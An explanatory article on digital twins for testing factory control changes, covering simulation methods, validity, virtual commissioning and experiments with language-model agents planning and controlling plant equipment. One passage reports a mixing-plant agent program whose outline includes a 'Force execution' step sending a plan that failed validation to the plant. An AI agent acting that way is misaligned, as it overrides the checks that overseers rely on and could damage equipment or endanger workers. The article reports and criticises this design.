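# Digital twins for testing industrial control changes, and how far people can check automated plans

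## Simulation models of factories and the route a change takes to the shop floor

A digital twin is a simulation model of a particular physical system, such as a machine or a production line, that engineers keep up to date with data from that system and use to inform or make decisions about it. Manufacturers use digital twins (twins for short) to monitor equipment, predict when it will need repair and plan production. They also use them to test changes to a machine's program or speed, the production schedule or the layout of the line before trying them on the plant.

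The main reason for this order is that control logic acts directly on machinery, so mistakes can have physical consequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), lists altered commands and alarm thresholds among the incidents that could damage equipment or endanger lives. NIST is referring to unauthorised changes, but an error in a well-meant change could do the same harm. Engineers can also stop a simulation, save its state and restart it from the same moment. Park, Easwaran and Andalam (2021), in *Challenges in Digital Twin Development for Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, point out that this lets engineers check rare situations that would take too long or cost too much to stage on real machines.

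A small invented line has three stations. Station 1 presses a bearing into a metal housing in 10 seconds. A robot arm at station 2 sets a cover on the housing in 14 seconds. Station 3 drives in the screws in 11 seconds. Parts wait between stations on short conveyors, called buffers, which hold eight parts each. Station 2 is the slowest, so the line finishes one part every 14 seconds, or about 257 an hour. An engineer proposes speeding up the arm so that station 2 needs only 10 seconds.

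### How a controller runs a machine

Each station has a controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machines in a fixed cycle. It is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged type developed in response to a 1968 request from General Motors for an electronic replacement for hard-wired relays.

The controller at station 2 reads a light sensor that shows whether a housing is in place, a switch that shows whether the gripper is closed, and a sensor that gives the arm's position. Its program uses these inputs to compute commands, such as closing the gripper or starting the arm motor. The controller writes the commands to its outputs, the motor and gripper respond, and the controller reads its inputs again. Engineers call one round of this loop a scan cycle, a term also used in LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026). The controller must finish each round within a time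 limit because a late command to a moving arm can do as much harm as a wrong one.

The speed of the arm is a setpoint, a target value that the control program adjusts the arm to reach and hold. The engineer's change could therefore be as small as one number, but it could still affect other equipment. If the program for the conveyor after station 2 assumes that parts arrive at least 12 seconds apart, cutting the station's time to 10 seconds per part breaks that assumption, even though the conveyor's code is unchanged.

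The software above the controllers works on longer timescales. Supervisory software, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many controllers, shows them to operators and sends setpoints back to the controllers. Scheduling software sets which orders the line makes, and in what sequence, over hours or days. A schedule based on 257 parts an hour is out of date as soon as station 2 runs faster.

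### Digital models, shadows and twins

Simulations of a plant are usually classified by the direction in which data flows automatically. Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the research literature this way. A digital model has no automatic link to the plant, so an engineer times the three stations with a stopwatch and types in the results. A digital shadow receives plant data automatically but sends nothing back. If station 2 slows from 14 seconds to 15, the value in the simulation updates to match. In a digital twin, data flows automatically in both directions, so a result from the simulation can change a setpoint on the line. Kritzinger and Karner found little literature on digital twins and more on models and shadows.

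Under a strict definition, a digital twin must have an automatic link from the simulation back to the plant, which excludes every plant where a person looks at the result and decides what to do with it. A looser definition suits the testing of changes better. It counts a simulation as a twin if it follows the plant's data and informs decisions about the plant, whether those decisions reach the plant automatically or through an engineer.

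Vendors use the term even more loosely, applying it to models, shadows and twins alike. *From Digital Twins to Twinning Systems* (Lugaresi and Vangheluwe, 2025) cites an online catalogue that listed 112 definitions of "digital twin" in May 2025. In Automation World's *Why Digital Twins Are Becoming Essential for Testing and Commissioning*, a Siemens manager recommends using a digital twin to validate a system before it is built. By the data-flow test that is a digital model, because there is no plant to take data from. In the same article, a Dassault Systèmes manager describes an aircraft maker's twin of a helicopter line that updates in real time to monitor production, which sounds like a shadow. Steve Mustard, an automation consultant also interviewed there, thinks the label could cover anything from a simple spreadsheet upwards. Anyone relying on a product sold as a twin needs to ask what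 data it receives, how often, and what it sends back.

Manufacturing has a common framework for twins, the ISO 23247 series from the International Organization for Standardization. Its first part, ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021), gives general principles and lists what a twin may represent, including people, materials, processes and documents as well as equipment. The fifth of what are now six parts, ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2026), covers links between twins from different stages of a product's life. A 2025 draft of that part, also titled *Automation systems and integration*, defines a digital twin as a "fit for purpose digital representation" with synchronisation between it and the thing it represents. That definition doesn't specify which way the data flows, so it seems to include some of what Kritzinger and Karner would class as shadows.

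A framework such as ISO 23247 is useful because it provides shared terms, reference models and interfaces. Without these, according to NIST's *Digital Twin Standardization*, twins remain costly one-off projects that cannot exchange information. ISO 23247 does not prescribe data formats or communication protocols. It lists accuracy as a requirement, but it is too general to establish whether a particular simulation represents station 2 correctly.

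### Two kinds of simulation

In a discrete-event simulation, the state of the model changes only at events such as a part arriving or a machine finishing. The program keeps a clock and a list of upcoming events, and jumps from each event to the next. On the three-station line, the first part enters station 1 at time zero, and the next event is its completion at 10 seconds. The program then moves the part to station 2, starts a second part at station 1, and adds two completions to the list, at 24 seconds for station 2 and 20 seconds for station 1. When a station finishes a part and the next buffer is full, the part stays in the station, which sits idle.

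This is enough to show effects of the proposal that a quick calculation would miss. Cutting station 2 from 14 seconds per part to 10 makes it 40 percent faster, but the line's output rises only 27 percent, from 257 parts an hour to 327, because station 3, at 11 seconds, is now the slowest. The queue also moves from station 2 to station 3. Before the change, parts fill the buffer in front of station 2 in under five minutes. Afterwards, station 2 delivers a part every 10 seconds and station 3 takes one every 11, so the buffer in front of station 3 gains one part every 110 seconds and is full after about a quarter of an hour.

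Real processing times vary, so a discrete-event simulation normally draws each one from a probability distribution and repeats the run many times. Lugaresi and Vangheluwe describe a case on a two-station laboratory line built from LEGO Mindstorms parts, with twelve circulating pallets. Station 2 begins to wear, and its processing time rises from a few seconds to roughly 9 to 14 seconds. The twin compares continuing at the slower pace and repairing the station at the end of the shift with stopping at once to repair it and then returning to full pace. The simulation predicts that the line will make 165 ± 3 parts in the rest of the shift under the first option and 209 ± 3 under the second, and the twin sends the line the instruction to stop for repair. Lugaresi and Vangheluwe do not report how many parts the line then made, so the case illustrates the method but does not test its accuracy.

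A physics-based simulation uses equations of motion, heat or fluid flow to calculate how quantities such as position, temperature or pressure change over time. For station 2, it would use the mass of the cover, the torque of the motor and the stiffness of the joints to calculate the arm's movement along its path in very small time steps. If the arm keeps the same path and every part of the movement speeds up equally, speeds rise by a factor of 14/10 = 1.4, but accelerations rise by the square of that, 1.96. Force is mass times acceleration, so the gripper has to hold the cover against nearly twice the inertial force. The arm may also overshoot when it brakes, and the simulation can show whether the cover then slips or hits the safety guard.

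A factory involves both continuous and discrete change. Park and colleagues give the examples of a workpiece moving along a conveyor, which is continuous, and a machine switching from active to idle when no workpiece has come for a while, which is discrete. Simulating a whole plant in physical detail would take too much computing, so they suggest combining detailed models of some components with coarse models of others, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Some twins contain neither kind of simulation and rely on machine learning from past data. Lugaresi and Vangheluwe call this approach model-free and associate it with processes too complex to model formally, such as semiconductor manufacturing.

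### Verification and validity

Verification checks that a simulation is built and computed as its designers intended. It should catch errors such as entering 100 seconds for station 1 instead of 10, or counting each finished part twice, and it doesn't require a visit to the plant. Validity is how well the simulation represents the physical system for a stated purpose, within a stated range of conditions. A simulation with no bugs still has poor validity if it ignores the frequent screw jams that raise station 3's real time to 13 seconds.

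The purpose matters because every model leaves out most of the world. Lugaresi and Vangheluwe illustrate this with a resistor, a basic electrical component. An engineer needs a drawing of its shape to see whether it fits on a circuit board. To find the current through it, the engineer needs the equation V = Ri, which doesn't include shape. Similarly, the discrete-event model of station 2 represents the arm as a delay of 10 seconds. That may be good enough to decide how large the buffer in front of station 3 should be, but it can't be used to check for collisions. The model contains no arm or guard, so it would give 327 parts an hour even if the arm struck the guard on its first move. A physics-based model of the arm contains no queue, so it can't be used to size the buffer.

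Lugaresi and Vangheluwe make the idea exact with what they call a validity frame. Take an experiment *e*, meaning a particular way of running the line, and carry it out both on the plant and in the simulation. Let *d* be the distance between the two results on the property of interest, and ε the largest distance the user will accept. The experiment belongs to the validity frame if

d(plant result of *e*, simulated result of *e*) ≤ ε.

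For the three-station line, the property might be parts per hour, with ε set at 5. If the plant makes 252 parts in an hour and the simulation gives 255, running at the present speed is inside the frame. The full frame may be infinite, so in practice engineers keep one finite collection of experiments that passed and another of experiments that failed. Station 2 at 10 seconds is in neither collection, because nobody has yet run the line that way. Lugaresi and Vangheluwe say the validity range must cover the system's whole operating range, and that decisions based on the model are otherwise meaningless. That condition is hard to meet when the proposal is to run a machine faster than ever before.

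### The five steps from proposal to monitoring

A change to the line passes through proposal, simulation, approval, deployment and monitoring. A proposed change is any alteration to control code, setpoints, schedule, robot program or layout that someone puts forward for deployment. For station 2, an engineer proposes a new arm speed and gives extra output as the reason. An optimisation program or an AI agent could also make such a proposal.

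Engineers simulate the line with and without the change and compare the results. The station 2 proposal needs at least a discrete-event model for the output and buffers and a physics-based model for the arm. If the change alters control code, engineers can add virtual commissioning, which runs the real or emulated code against a simulated machine.

The results then go to the approver, the person who must consent before the plant deploys the change. For station 2, the approver might see a predicted gain of 27 percent and a report that the arm clears the guard, and must judge whether those results are enough to act on. Some systems omit this step. On the LEGO line, the twin selected the better option and sent it for execution without asking an approver, which is easy to accept because the worst outcome there is a jammed toy conveyor.

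Deployment means loading the change into the physical controller over a cable or a network. NIST advises plants to keep a PLC's key switch in the "Run" position except while someone is actively programming it, so at a plant that follows this advice, somebody must also turn a key before loading a new program. NIST recommends testing security patches under field conditions on a separate test system, where possible, before installing them. A factory with a spare robot arm could test the new speed the same way.

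Monitoring compares the plant after the change with what the simulation predicted. Lugaresi and Vangheluwe describe software that continuously measures the distance between observed and simulated behaviour over a moving window of time and raises a notification when the distance passes a threshold. The notification does not identify the cause. If the line makes 20 parts an hour fewer than predicted, the faster gripper may be dropping covers, which is a fault in the plant. The new speed may instead be outside the simulation's validity range, or wear may have changed the plant so that it no longer matches the twin. An engineer has to find the cause before deciding whether to repair the gripper, correct the model or put the old speed back.

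## Testing a proposed change in simulation

The proposal for station 2 changes a number in a controller and the pace of the whole line, so engineers need to test both the control program and the flow of parts.

### Virtual commissioning

During commissioning, engineers start a machine, run its program and correct what goes wrong. In virtual commissioning, they first run the program against a simulated machine. The simulation receives a command such as "close gripper", calculates how the machine would respond and returns the resulting sensor readings. The program uses those readings to compute its next command, as it would on the line. This cycle of commands and readings is the "loop" in the names of the three usual forms of virtual commissioning, which differ in how much of the control system is real.

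| Form | Control logic | Controller | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | A model of the logic | None | Simulated |
| Software-in-the-loop | The real program | Emulated on an ordinary computer | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real program | Real | Simulated |

In model-in-the-loop testing, an engineer draws the control logic as a diagram and a computer runs the diagram directly. This can reveal design mistakes, such as a gripper that waits for the arm to move while the arm waits for the gripper to close. These mistakes are easy to correct at this stage because nobody has written any controller code. For the same reason, model-in-the-loop testing can't reveal coding errors, and a strict definition of virtual commissioning excludes it.

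Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual PLC program on software that imitates the PLC. Suppose the program for the conveyor after station 2 starts a 12-second timer whenever a part passes its light sensor, and ignores the sensor until the timer ends. When parts arrive 14 seconds apart, the timer filters out false signals without missing any parts. When they arrive 10 seconds apart, the program registers the parts at 0 and 20 seconds but ignores those at 10 and 30, so it loses track of every second part. Running the real program reveals this error within half a minute, but a diagram of the conveyor that leaves out the timer would not.

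A simulation test can find a misnamed variable or a program that fails to restart after an emergency stop. Engineers can also make the simulated gripper jam or a sensor stick, and they can simulate a whole shift in minutes. But an ordinary computer doesn't run the program at the same speed as the PLC, so timing faults can stay hidden.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the physical controller, through its normal wiring or network, to a computer that simulates the machine. Suppose the faster arm needs a longer calculation, so that one scan cycle takes 12 milliseconds when the limit is 10. The delay may not show up on a fast office computer, but the physical controller will stop with a fault. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can also reveal wrong network addresses, lost messages and differences between the emulated controller and the real one. It costs more because the plant needs a spare controller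 and the simulation has to run in real time, which also means that an eight-hour shift takes eight hours to test.

All three forms simulate the machine, so none of them can reveal that the gripper pads are worn, or that the safety guard is two centimetres from its position on the drawing, unless someone has measured this and added it to the model. The tests also cover only the situations someone thought to run. On an existing line, engineers can at least check the model first by running the current program unchanged. If the simulated station doesn't reproduce the current 14-second cycle, they have little reason to trust its result for a 10-second cycle.

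### What-if runs on a model of production flow

Virtual commissioning can show that the new program works at station 2, but not how many more parts the line will make. To estimate that, engineers run a discrete-event simulation with and without the change.

Modellers first load the current state of the line: how many parts each buffer holds, how far along each station is with its current part, which machines are broken and which orders are waiting. This starting state can change the result. Suppose station 3 has just been repaired and the buffer in front of it is full, with eight parts. With the slower arm at station 2, the buffer would take about seven minutes to run empty. Until then, station 3 finishes a part every 11 seconds with either arm speed, so the faster arm gains nothing. The starting state matters less for questions about the long run, and modellers usually discard the start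 of each run.

The engineers then copy the model and change only station 2's time in the copy, from 14 seconds to 10. They run both versions many times, because a single run could include an unusually lucky or unlucky set of breakdowns. Each run, or replication, draws its processing times and breakdowns from distributions called input models.

Let Y be the number of parts the present line makes in one simulated shift, and Z the number the changed line makes in the matching shift. The engineers calculate the difference D = Z − Y for each of *n* pairs of shifts, then the mean and the standard deviation *s* of those differences. A 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is

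mean of D ± t × s / √n,

where t depends on the number of pairs and is about 2.26 for ten. If ten pairs of eight-hour shifts give a mean gain of 430 parts with a standard deviation of 63, the interval is 430 ± 45 parts. Without breakdowns or variation, the gain would be 70 parts an hour, or 560 a shift.

Matching the shifts means using the same random numbers in both versions, so that the same breakdown strikes both at the same moment and its effect largely cancels out. The variance of the difference is

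Var(D) = Var(Y) + Var(Z) − 2 Cov(Y, Z).

Engineers can run the current and proposed versions with the same random numbers so that their outputs are correlated. If each version's output has a standard deviation of 100 parts and the correlation is 0.8, the difference between the outputs has a standard deviation of 63 parts. With independent random numbers, it would be 141 parts, and the engineers would need five times as many runs for the same precision.

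This interval covers only the random variation inside the model. Ten thousand runs would shrink it almost to nothing, even if a processing time in the model were wrong. If screw jams raise station 3's real time from 11 seconds to 13, the faster arm increases the line's output by about 8 percent instead of 27. If the engineers try hundreds of settings and report only the best one, the result also looks better than it should.

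### The PepsiCo figures

Siemens sells software called Digital Twin Composer for building twins of whole plants, and PepsiCo uses it. In 2026 the companies claimed that this approach finds up to 90 percent of potential issues before anyone changes the physical plant, and that it has raised throughput by 20 percent. No outside check of either figure seems to be public.

It's unclear what the 90 percent is a share of. The natural total would be all the problems a change would cause, including those the simulation missed, but nobody knows that number until the changed plant has run for some time. If the simulation finds 18 problems and engineers find two more at start-up, the share is 90 percent. If four more appear over the following months, it drops to 75 percent. The total could instead be the possible problems engineers listed beforehand, which would leave out any they hadn't thought of.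 "Up to" also suggests that 90 percent was the best result, not the usual one.

The throughput claim is easier to check in principle because factories count what they make. A checker would need to know which lines and periods the companies compared, and whether the product mix or staffing changed in between. Even a real 20 percent gain wouldn't show that the twin was accurate. The companies would have to publish the simulation's predicted gain alongside the actual one.

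### Letting an AI agent propose, test and retry

An AI agent can also do the proposing. The agents in the research described here use a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that writes a response to a written request, called a prompt. Other software turns the response into commands or settings. Because the model can write a plan that is impossible or dangerous, researchers put it in a loop with a check:

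1. The agent receives a description of the plant, its current state and a goal.
2. It proposes a plan.
3. A simulation carries out the plan.
4. A validator, which may be a set of fixed rules or another language model, compares the result with the plant's limits.
5. If the plan fails, the reason goes into a new prompt and the agent tries again.
6. After a set number of failures the loop stops, and something else has to happen.

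At station 2, the agent might first propose a time of 8 seconds, which would multiply the force on the cover by (14/8)², or about 3.1. If the gripper can hold at most 2.5 times the present force, the simulated cover slips and the validator rejects the plan. The agent might then propose 10 seconds, which multiplies the force by 1.96, so the plan passes.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, measured how much retries help in a deliberately abstract task, with no real or simulated plant. They gave language models a finite state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the moves allowed between them. A robot station, for example, might have to go from "jammed" to "gripper open" to "arm at home" before it could return to "running". The model had to find an allowed route from a fault state to the normal one, and had up to five retries if it proposed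 a forbidden move.

The experiment used 200 random state machines, 20 in each of ten sizes, although the abstract gives 180. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid route at the first attempt in 93 percent of cases on average, and in all of them after retries. With retries, the smaller GPT-4o-mini improved from 84 percent to 100, and Llama 3.2, a much smaller open model, improved only from 53 percent to 61.

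Llama's results show why retries can't be treated as independent attempts. On the largest state machines, with 25 states, it succeeded on the first attempt in 25 percent of cases. If each of the five retries had the same independent chance of success, the overall rate would have been 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82 percent, but it was only 30 percent. Vyas and Mercangöz found that in most retries the model returned to routes it had already tried, despite instructions to avoid them. Ordinary search algorithms solve this kind of puzzle reliably and very quickly, so the experiment is better evidence of how language models respond to correction than of the best way to plan a recovery.

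### A clogged pipe in a simulated plant

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to factory work. In a simulated mixing plant, a pump moved liquid from three tanks into a fourth. When a pipe clogged, an LLM agent was supposed to compensate by raising the pump's power. At each step, the agent proposed valve and pump settings, a digital twin simulated them, and a script checked the result against fixed rules. The system then applied the settings that passed to the simulated plant. Because the test didn't use a physical plant, it doesn't show how this process copes when one behaves differently from its twin.

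Gill and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with three kinds of plant description each. Each of the six combinations called for 15 actions. GPT-4o got all 15 right with one retry when given a plain-English description, but got 12 right with six retries when given the simulation's source code instead. Across all six combinations, the agents took 79 of the 90 expected actions, plus three wrong valve actions. The 11 missing actions were all pump adjustments, the part of the job that the fault made necessary.

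The sample is very small. It covers one type of fault, and each score seems to come from a single run, since Gill and colleagues set the models to give the most repeatable answers they could and saw this as reducing the need for repeat runs. It's also uncertain how much of the diagnosis the agent did itself. They write that the model must detect the fault from sensor readings, but their outline of the program includes the type of fault among the agent's inputs.

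### Two laboratory heaters

Vyas and Mercangöz used physical equipment on a very small scale in their second case study. They set up two laboratory heaters, pointed a fan at one, and asked a language model to keep the average temperature at a target. The model proposed a power for each heater for the next 30 seconds. One validator checked whether the average would move closer to the target, and another checked that the powers were within the permitted range.

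They compared this with a PID controller, the standard method for such jobs. A PID controller measures the error *e*, the difference between the target and the actual temperature, and sets the heater power *u* by a formula:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt.

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ to suit the equipment.

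On the physical heaters, the mean error, presumably in degrees, was 0.76 with the PID controller and 1.03 with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In a simulation of the heaters, the errors were 0.21 and 0.62. GPT-3.5's error was therefore 35 percent larger on the hardware and nearly three times as large in simulation, although the abstract describes the two methods' performance as similar. Vyas and Mercangöz do not report how many times they repeated each run. GPT-3.5 is the only language model with a result clearly labelled as coming from the physical heaters.

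The difference in delay between the physical and simulated setups matters more for anyone planning to use such a loop. On the physical setup, the language-model system took an average of 34 seconds to decide, over 53 decisions, and 73 seconds at most, while each command was meant to last 30 seconds. The heaters kept heating while the model worked, so the temperatures in its prompt were out of date by the time it answered. This led to more rejected proposals and even longer delays. In simulation, decisions took 12 seconds on average, and the researchers paused the simulated heaters while the model worked. Pausing made the runs easier to repeat, but it removed one of the main difficulties of controlling a real machine.

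The models also made physics errors. One calculation treated two heaters at different temperatures as if they needed equal power, and another left out the heat lost to the room. In a 30-second comparison, a model predicted a temperature of 309.5 kelvin, while the heat equations gave 306.2. An error of 3.3 degrees is large when the aim is to stay within about one degree of the target, which is a good reason to leave such calculations to a simulation.

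According to the abstract, removing the retry loop also showed how critical it was to the heater experiment. However, the text and tables give no results for heaters controlled without the loop, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest comparison is from the state-machine task, which involved no physics. There, retries raised GPT-4o's score by 7 percentage points over its first-attempt score.

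### When the retries run out

A loop that limits retries needs a safe response when it reaches the limit. Vyas and Mercangöz describe a safety override that hands control to a cautious fallback policy or a human operator. Gill and colleagues describe a safety system that can shut the plant down or call for manual intervention. Both designs are sensible, but their experiments worked differently.

In the heater experiment, the system applied the best available action once it had used up its attempts. In the published outline of the mixing-plant program, the program sends its last proposal to the plant even though it has failed validation, a step labelled "Force execution". This did no damage because the plant was simulated. At station 2, the same rule could run the arm at a speed the simulation had just shown to be too fast. Anyone assessing such a system needs to check what it does after the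 last failed attempt as well as how often it succeeds.

### Plans for a physical production line

The longest series of experiments on physical production equipment comes from the University of Stuttgart, where Yuchen Xia and colleagues connected language models to a laboratory line. The line has modules for storage, inspection, machining, painting and laser work, and a robot that carries parts between them. In *Towards autonomous system* (Xia, Shenoy and colleagues, 2023), a manager agent turned a customer's request into a sequence of steps such as "retrieve a workpiece" and "drill", and other agents turned each step into commands for a particular machine. What the researchers call the digital twin supplied descriptions of the machines and the addresses for controlling them, but it did not simulate a plan before the line carried it out.

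One study evaluated 50 plans generated by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Of these, 48 could run without an error and 44 would make the right product, but only three would do so without unnecessary steps. Checking only that each command was valid would have passed four plans that made the wrong product.

An example in the published prompt shows how easily this can happen. The request is for a steel nameplate with a painted logo, but the sample answer given to teach the agent sends the part to the laser module instead of the painting module. Every step in that plan could run, but the customer would get a logo made by laser.

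The line carried out production steps in a demonstration, but it's unclear how many of the 50 plans it ran. The 2023 article calls them generated samples. Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes 50 distinct tasks, with 88 percent of the plans successfully executed on the automation system. The 2023 article is more detailed and supports a claim about 50 written plans, so it would be unsafe to read the result as 44 successful production runs.

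In a later version of the system, sensors and machines logged events as they happened, and the agent read the log and chose the next command. *Incorporating Large Language Models into Production Systems for Enhanced Task Automation* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this version on 100 situations. Half were routine tasks with instructions in the prompt, and half were events that the prompt did not cover, such as a part failing to arrive although the conveyor had run. In that case, "wait five seconds" is a valid command but a poor one, and the evaluators wanted the agent to alert a supervisor. GPT-4o's commands were effective in 88 percent of the situations, and those of the small model Llama-3-8B in 53 percent. Most of the situations were synthetic, and Xia and colleagues say that a person still has to approve the system's decisions.

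The thesis reports another 100 test cases, scored by whether the agent's command matched a reference answer. GPT-4o scored 81 percent overall, with 100 percent on routine cases and 41 percent on exceptions. These percentages imply 68 routine cases and 32 exceptions, so it got about 13 of the exceptions right. After further training on examples from the line, it got all 100 cases right. That is encouraging for events like those in the training examples, but Xia warns that such training changes how a model responds to every input, and recommends it only where engineers know what inputs to expect. After the same training, one of the other models, made by the French company Mistral, dropped from 19 percent to 9 percent on exceptions.

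The models in these experiments all date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but the gap in the test designs would remain. In a separate study, the Stuttgart group did connect agents to a simulation, and the agents adjusted how materials were mixed in a simulated container. Xia judged that system by observation, without a success rate, and notes that its settings could look plausible but be physically invalid. He lists automatic checks that combine simulation with formal verification as future work.

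None of these experiments tested an agent's plan in a simulation and then measured how well that plan worked on physical production equipment. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), a more recent paper on combining language models with twins, likewise concludes that researchers still need to confirm whether evidence from a twin applies to physical operations.

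## Why a physical line departs from its simulation

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulation predicts and what the physical system does under the same conditions. If the simulation predicts 327 parts an hour with the faster arm and the line makes 290, the gap is 37 parts an hour. If the line ran short of housings that day, the comparison is fair only if the simulation included the same shortage.

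Robotics researchers have classified the causes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), for example, separates errors in dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. A production line also has queues, breakdowns and workers, so a list for factories has to be longer.

### Wrong input models

A simulation can have the right average for every machine and still predict the wrong output. Suppose the faster arm at station 2 is down 5 percent of the time, which could mean a 30-second stop every ten minutes or a 20-minute stop every 400 minutes. After the change, the buffer in front of station 3 is normally full, and its eight parts keep the station busy for 88 seconds. A 30-second stop therefore loses no output, but a 20-minute stop leaves station 3 idle for about 18.5 minutes and loses about 100 parts.

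An engineer who knows only the 5 percent figure could easily choose the wrong distribution, and so could one who relies on a maintenance log, if operators clear short stops without recording them. With the wrong distribution, each simulated machine looks right on its own, but the queues and total output don't match the plant's.

### Wrong physical parameters

Physics-based simulations need values for mass, friction, stiffness and heat loss. Some of these change over time and are hard to measure, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* points out, and simulators simplify contact between surfaces to save computing time. Motors and gears add further errors. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which concerns robotic grasping, lists play between gear teeth, static friction, slow motor response and an inexact relation between a motor's current and its torque.

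If the friction coefficient entered for the gripper at station 2 is too high, the simulation will overstate its grip. In the simulation, the gripper can hold the cover against 2.5 times the present force, and the 10-second cycle needs 1.96 times. The force a gripper can resist by friction is proportional to the friction coefficient. If the engineer entered 0.6 but the real covers are slightly oily and have a coefficient of 0.4, the true limit is 2.5 × 0.4/0.6, or about 1.7 times the present force, and the real cover would slip in the 10-second cycle.

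Heat loss produces a different symptom. An oven that cures glue follows, roughly,

C dT/dt = P − h(T − T_room),

where T is its temperature, P the heating power, C the heat needed to warm it by one degree and h the heat it loses per second for each degree above the room. At constant power it settles P/h degrees above room temperature. With 600 watts and a modelled h of 5, that is 120 degrees. If the real h is 6, it is 100. At 300 watts the error is only 10 degrees, so a check at low power would make the model look better than it is at high power.

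*Physical AI* (2026) recommends finding such errors by sending identical commands to the simulation and the hardware and comparing the responses. Overshoot, sluggish movement and unexpected slipping or jamming suggest that the simulated dynamics are wrong.

### Missing structure

Adjusting parameters can't correct for something missing from the model. For example, an operator beside station 3 might spend two minutes straightening each cover that the arm sets crookedly. This work could be left out of the model because it isn't in the procedure and the finished parts are fine. If one cover in fifty is crooked at the present speed, the operator straightens about five an hour. If the faster arm leaves one in ten crooked, there are 33 an hour, which take 66 minutes to straighten. The simulation wouldn't show this problem, because its covers are always straight.

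Park and colleagues list poor documentation and an unsuitable choice of model among the reasons a twin departs from its plant. The simulation's test for success can also be too loose, which shows up as a run of simulated successes that fail on the line. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulated insertion that counts as successful because the part reaches the right depth, although it wouldn't hold in a real fixture. At station 1, the simulation might count a bearing as pressed in even when the housing is too wide to grip it.

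Rare events are particularly hard to simulate. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) notes that simulated data is usually clean and often lacks the rare events found in real data. In September 2026, Daniel Scuzzarello, a vice-president of Siemens's industrial software business, told the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) that there is no reliable way to guarantee that a simulation will anticipate every situation on a real shop floor. Siemens sells such simulations, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their limits. He sees their purpose as finding more failures before start-up, and still wants tests on real equipment under controlled conditions.

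### Controller timing and network delay

A physical controller receives sensor readings late, and its commands take time to arrive. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a study of robot failures, notes that simulations often don't fully model these delays or the way a real arm flexes.

If the arm had to pick covers from a belt moving at half a metre per second, a 30-millisecond delay would put each cover 15 millimetres further along than expected. Engineers could correct a constant delay by aiming 15 millimetres ahead. But if network traffic made the delay vary between 10 and 50 milliseconds, the arm would still miss by up to 10 millimetres in either direction. Typically, the arm makes the correct movement at the wrong place or time, and the fault may appear only when the network is busy.

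Motors also take time to respond. In Park and colleagues' simplest conveyor model, the belt reaches full speed at once, but in their refined version it accelerates for two seconds. During that time it covers half the distance it would at full speed, so each start puts the part one second behind the simpler model's prediction.

Timing between computers also matters. Savolainen and Knudsen (2021), in *Contrasting Digital Twin Vision of Manufacturing with the Industrial Reality*, cite a case in which millisecond differences between databases could disrupt robot coordination. Park and colleagues add that many proposed twins are unsuitable for controlling fast machinery because they exchange data through the cloud or over networks with no guaranteed response time.

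### Faulty or missing sensor data

A twin follows the plant through the plant's sensors, so it has no information about what happens between them. Park and colleagues give the example of a part on a conveyor between two light sensors. The twin can only estimate the part's position from the motor's speed. If the sensors are three metres apart and the belt moves at 0.2 metres per second, the twin could keep showing the part on the belt for up to 15 seconds after someone removed it. An electronic tag on the part would help, but a more detailed model of the belt wouldn't.

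Wrong readings are harder to notice than missing ones. If the oven's thermometer reads three degrees high and engineers adjust the model to match it, the model will reproduce the error. Zare and Lazarova-Molnar (2024) point out in *Validation of Digital Twins in Labor-Intensive Manufacturing* that a twin can match the collected data and still misrepresent the plant if nobody has checked the data. They compared seven published approaches to validating twins and found that most assumed the data was sound.

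Savolainen and Knudsen ask what data a typical plant can supply. Most plants already have systems that record machine control, production, laboratory results and orders, but machines mostly exchange single values, such as whether a motor is on or a tank is below a threshold. To coordinate several machines, a twin would also need their past and probable future states. The records also differ in detail and frequency, and one machine may report every second while another reports once a shift. Savolainen and Knudsen recommend simulating the whole system at the coarser level instead of inventing the missing values.

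Better sensors would solve part of this, but managers have little incentive to pay for data that might become useful only years later. Sending results back to the plant is also hard, because the connection must pass through the firewalls that protect the control software. Savolainen and Knudsen base these points on published research and their own experience of industrial projects. They did not measure how much each limitation adds to the gap, and some of the software limits they describe may have eased since 2021.

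### The behaviour of workers

Machines of the same type usually perform similarly, but Zare and Lazarova-Molnar note that workers can perform the same task differently depending on their age, physical ability and attitude.

Average times can hide the effect. If people drove the screws at station 3 by hand, one worker might take 9 seconds and another 13. A model that uses the average of 11 predicts 327 parts an hour on every shift. With the slower worker, the line makes 277. With the faster one, it makes 360, because stations 1 and 2 can't deliver parts more often than every 10 seconds. The model is wrong on both shifts, and its prediction is slightly too high on average because the faster worker spends time waiting for parts.

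People may also work faster when a queue builds up, skip a check near the end of a shift or help at another station. A fixed distribution of processing times represents none of this. Recording each worker's times would help, but it raises legal and privacy problems, and workers may refuse to cooperate if they don't trust the system. Removing names protects workers but can remove the information needed to tell a slow worker from a worn tool. Zare and Lazarova-Molnar suggest relying more on people who know the work. Their paper is a review and gives no measurements of how much worker variability affects a twin's predictions.

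### Drift

All of these errors can be present on the day engineers finish the model. Drift develops later, as the plant changes and a twin that was accurate when it was built or last updated becomes less so.

Wear makes a physical line depart from its simulation gradually. Suppose the true limit of the gripper at station 2 starts at 2.5 times the present force and falls by 0.02 a week as the pads wear. After 27 weeks it drops below the 1.96 that the faster cycle needs. A simulation that still uses 2.5 will keep predicting that the cover stays in place.

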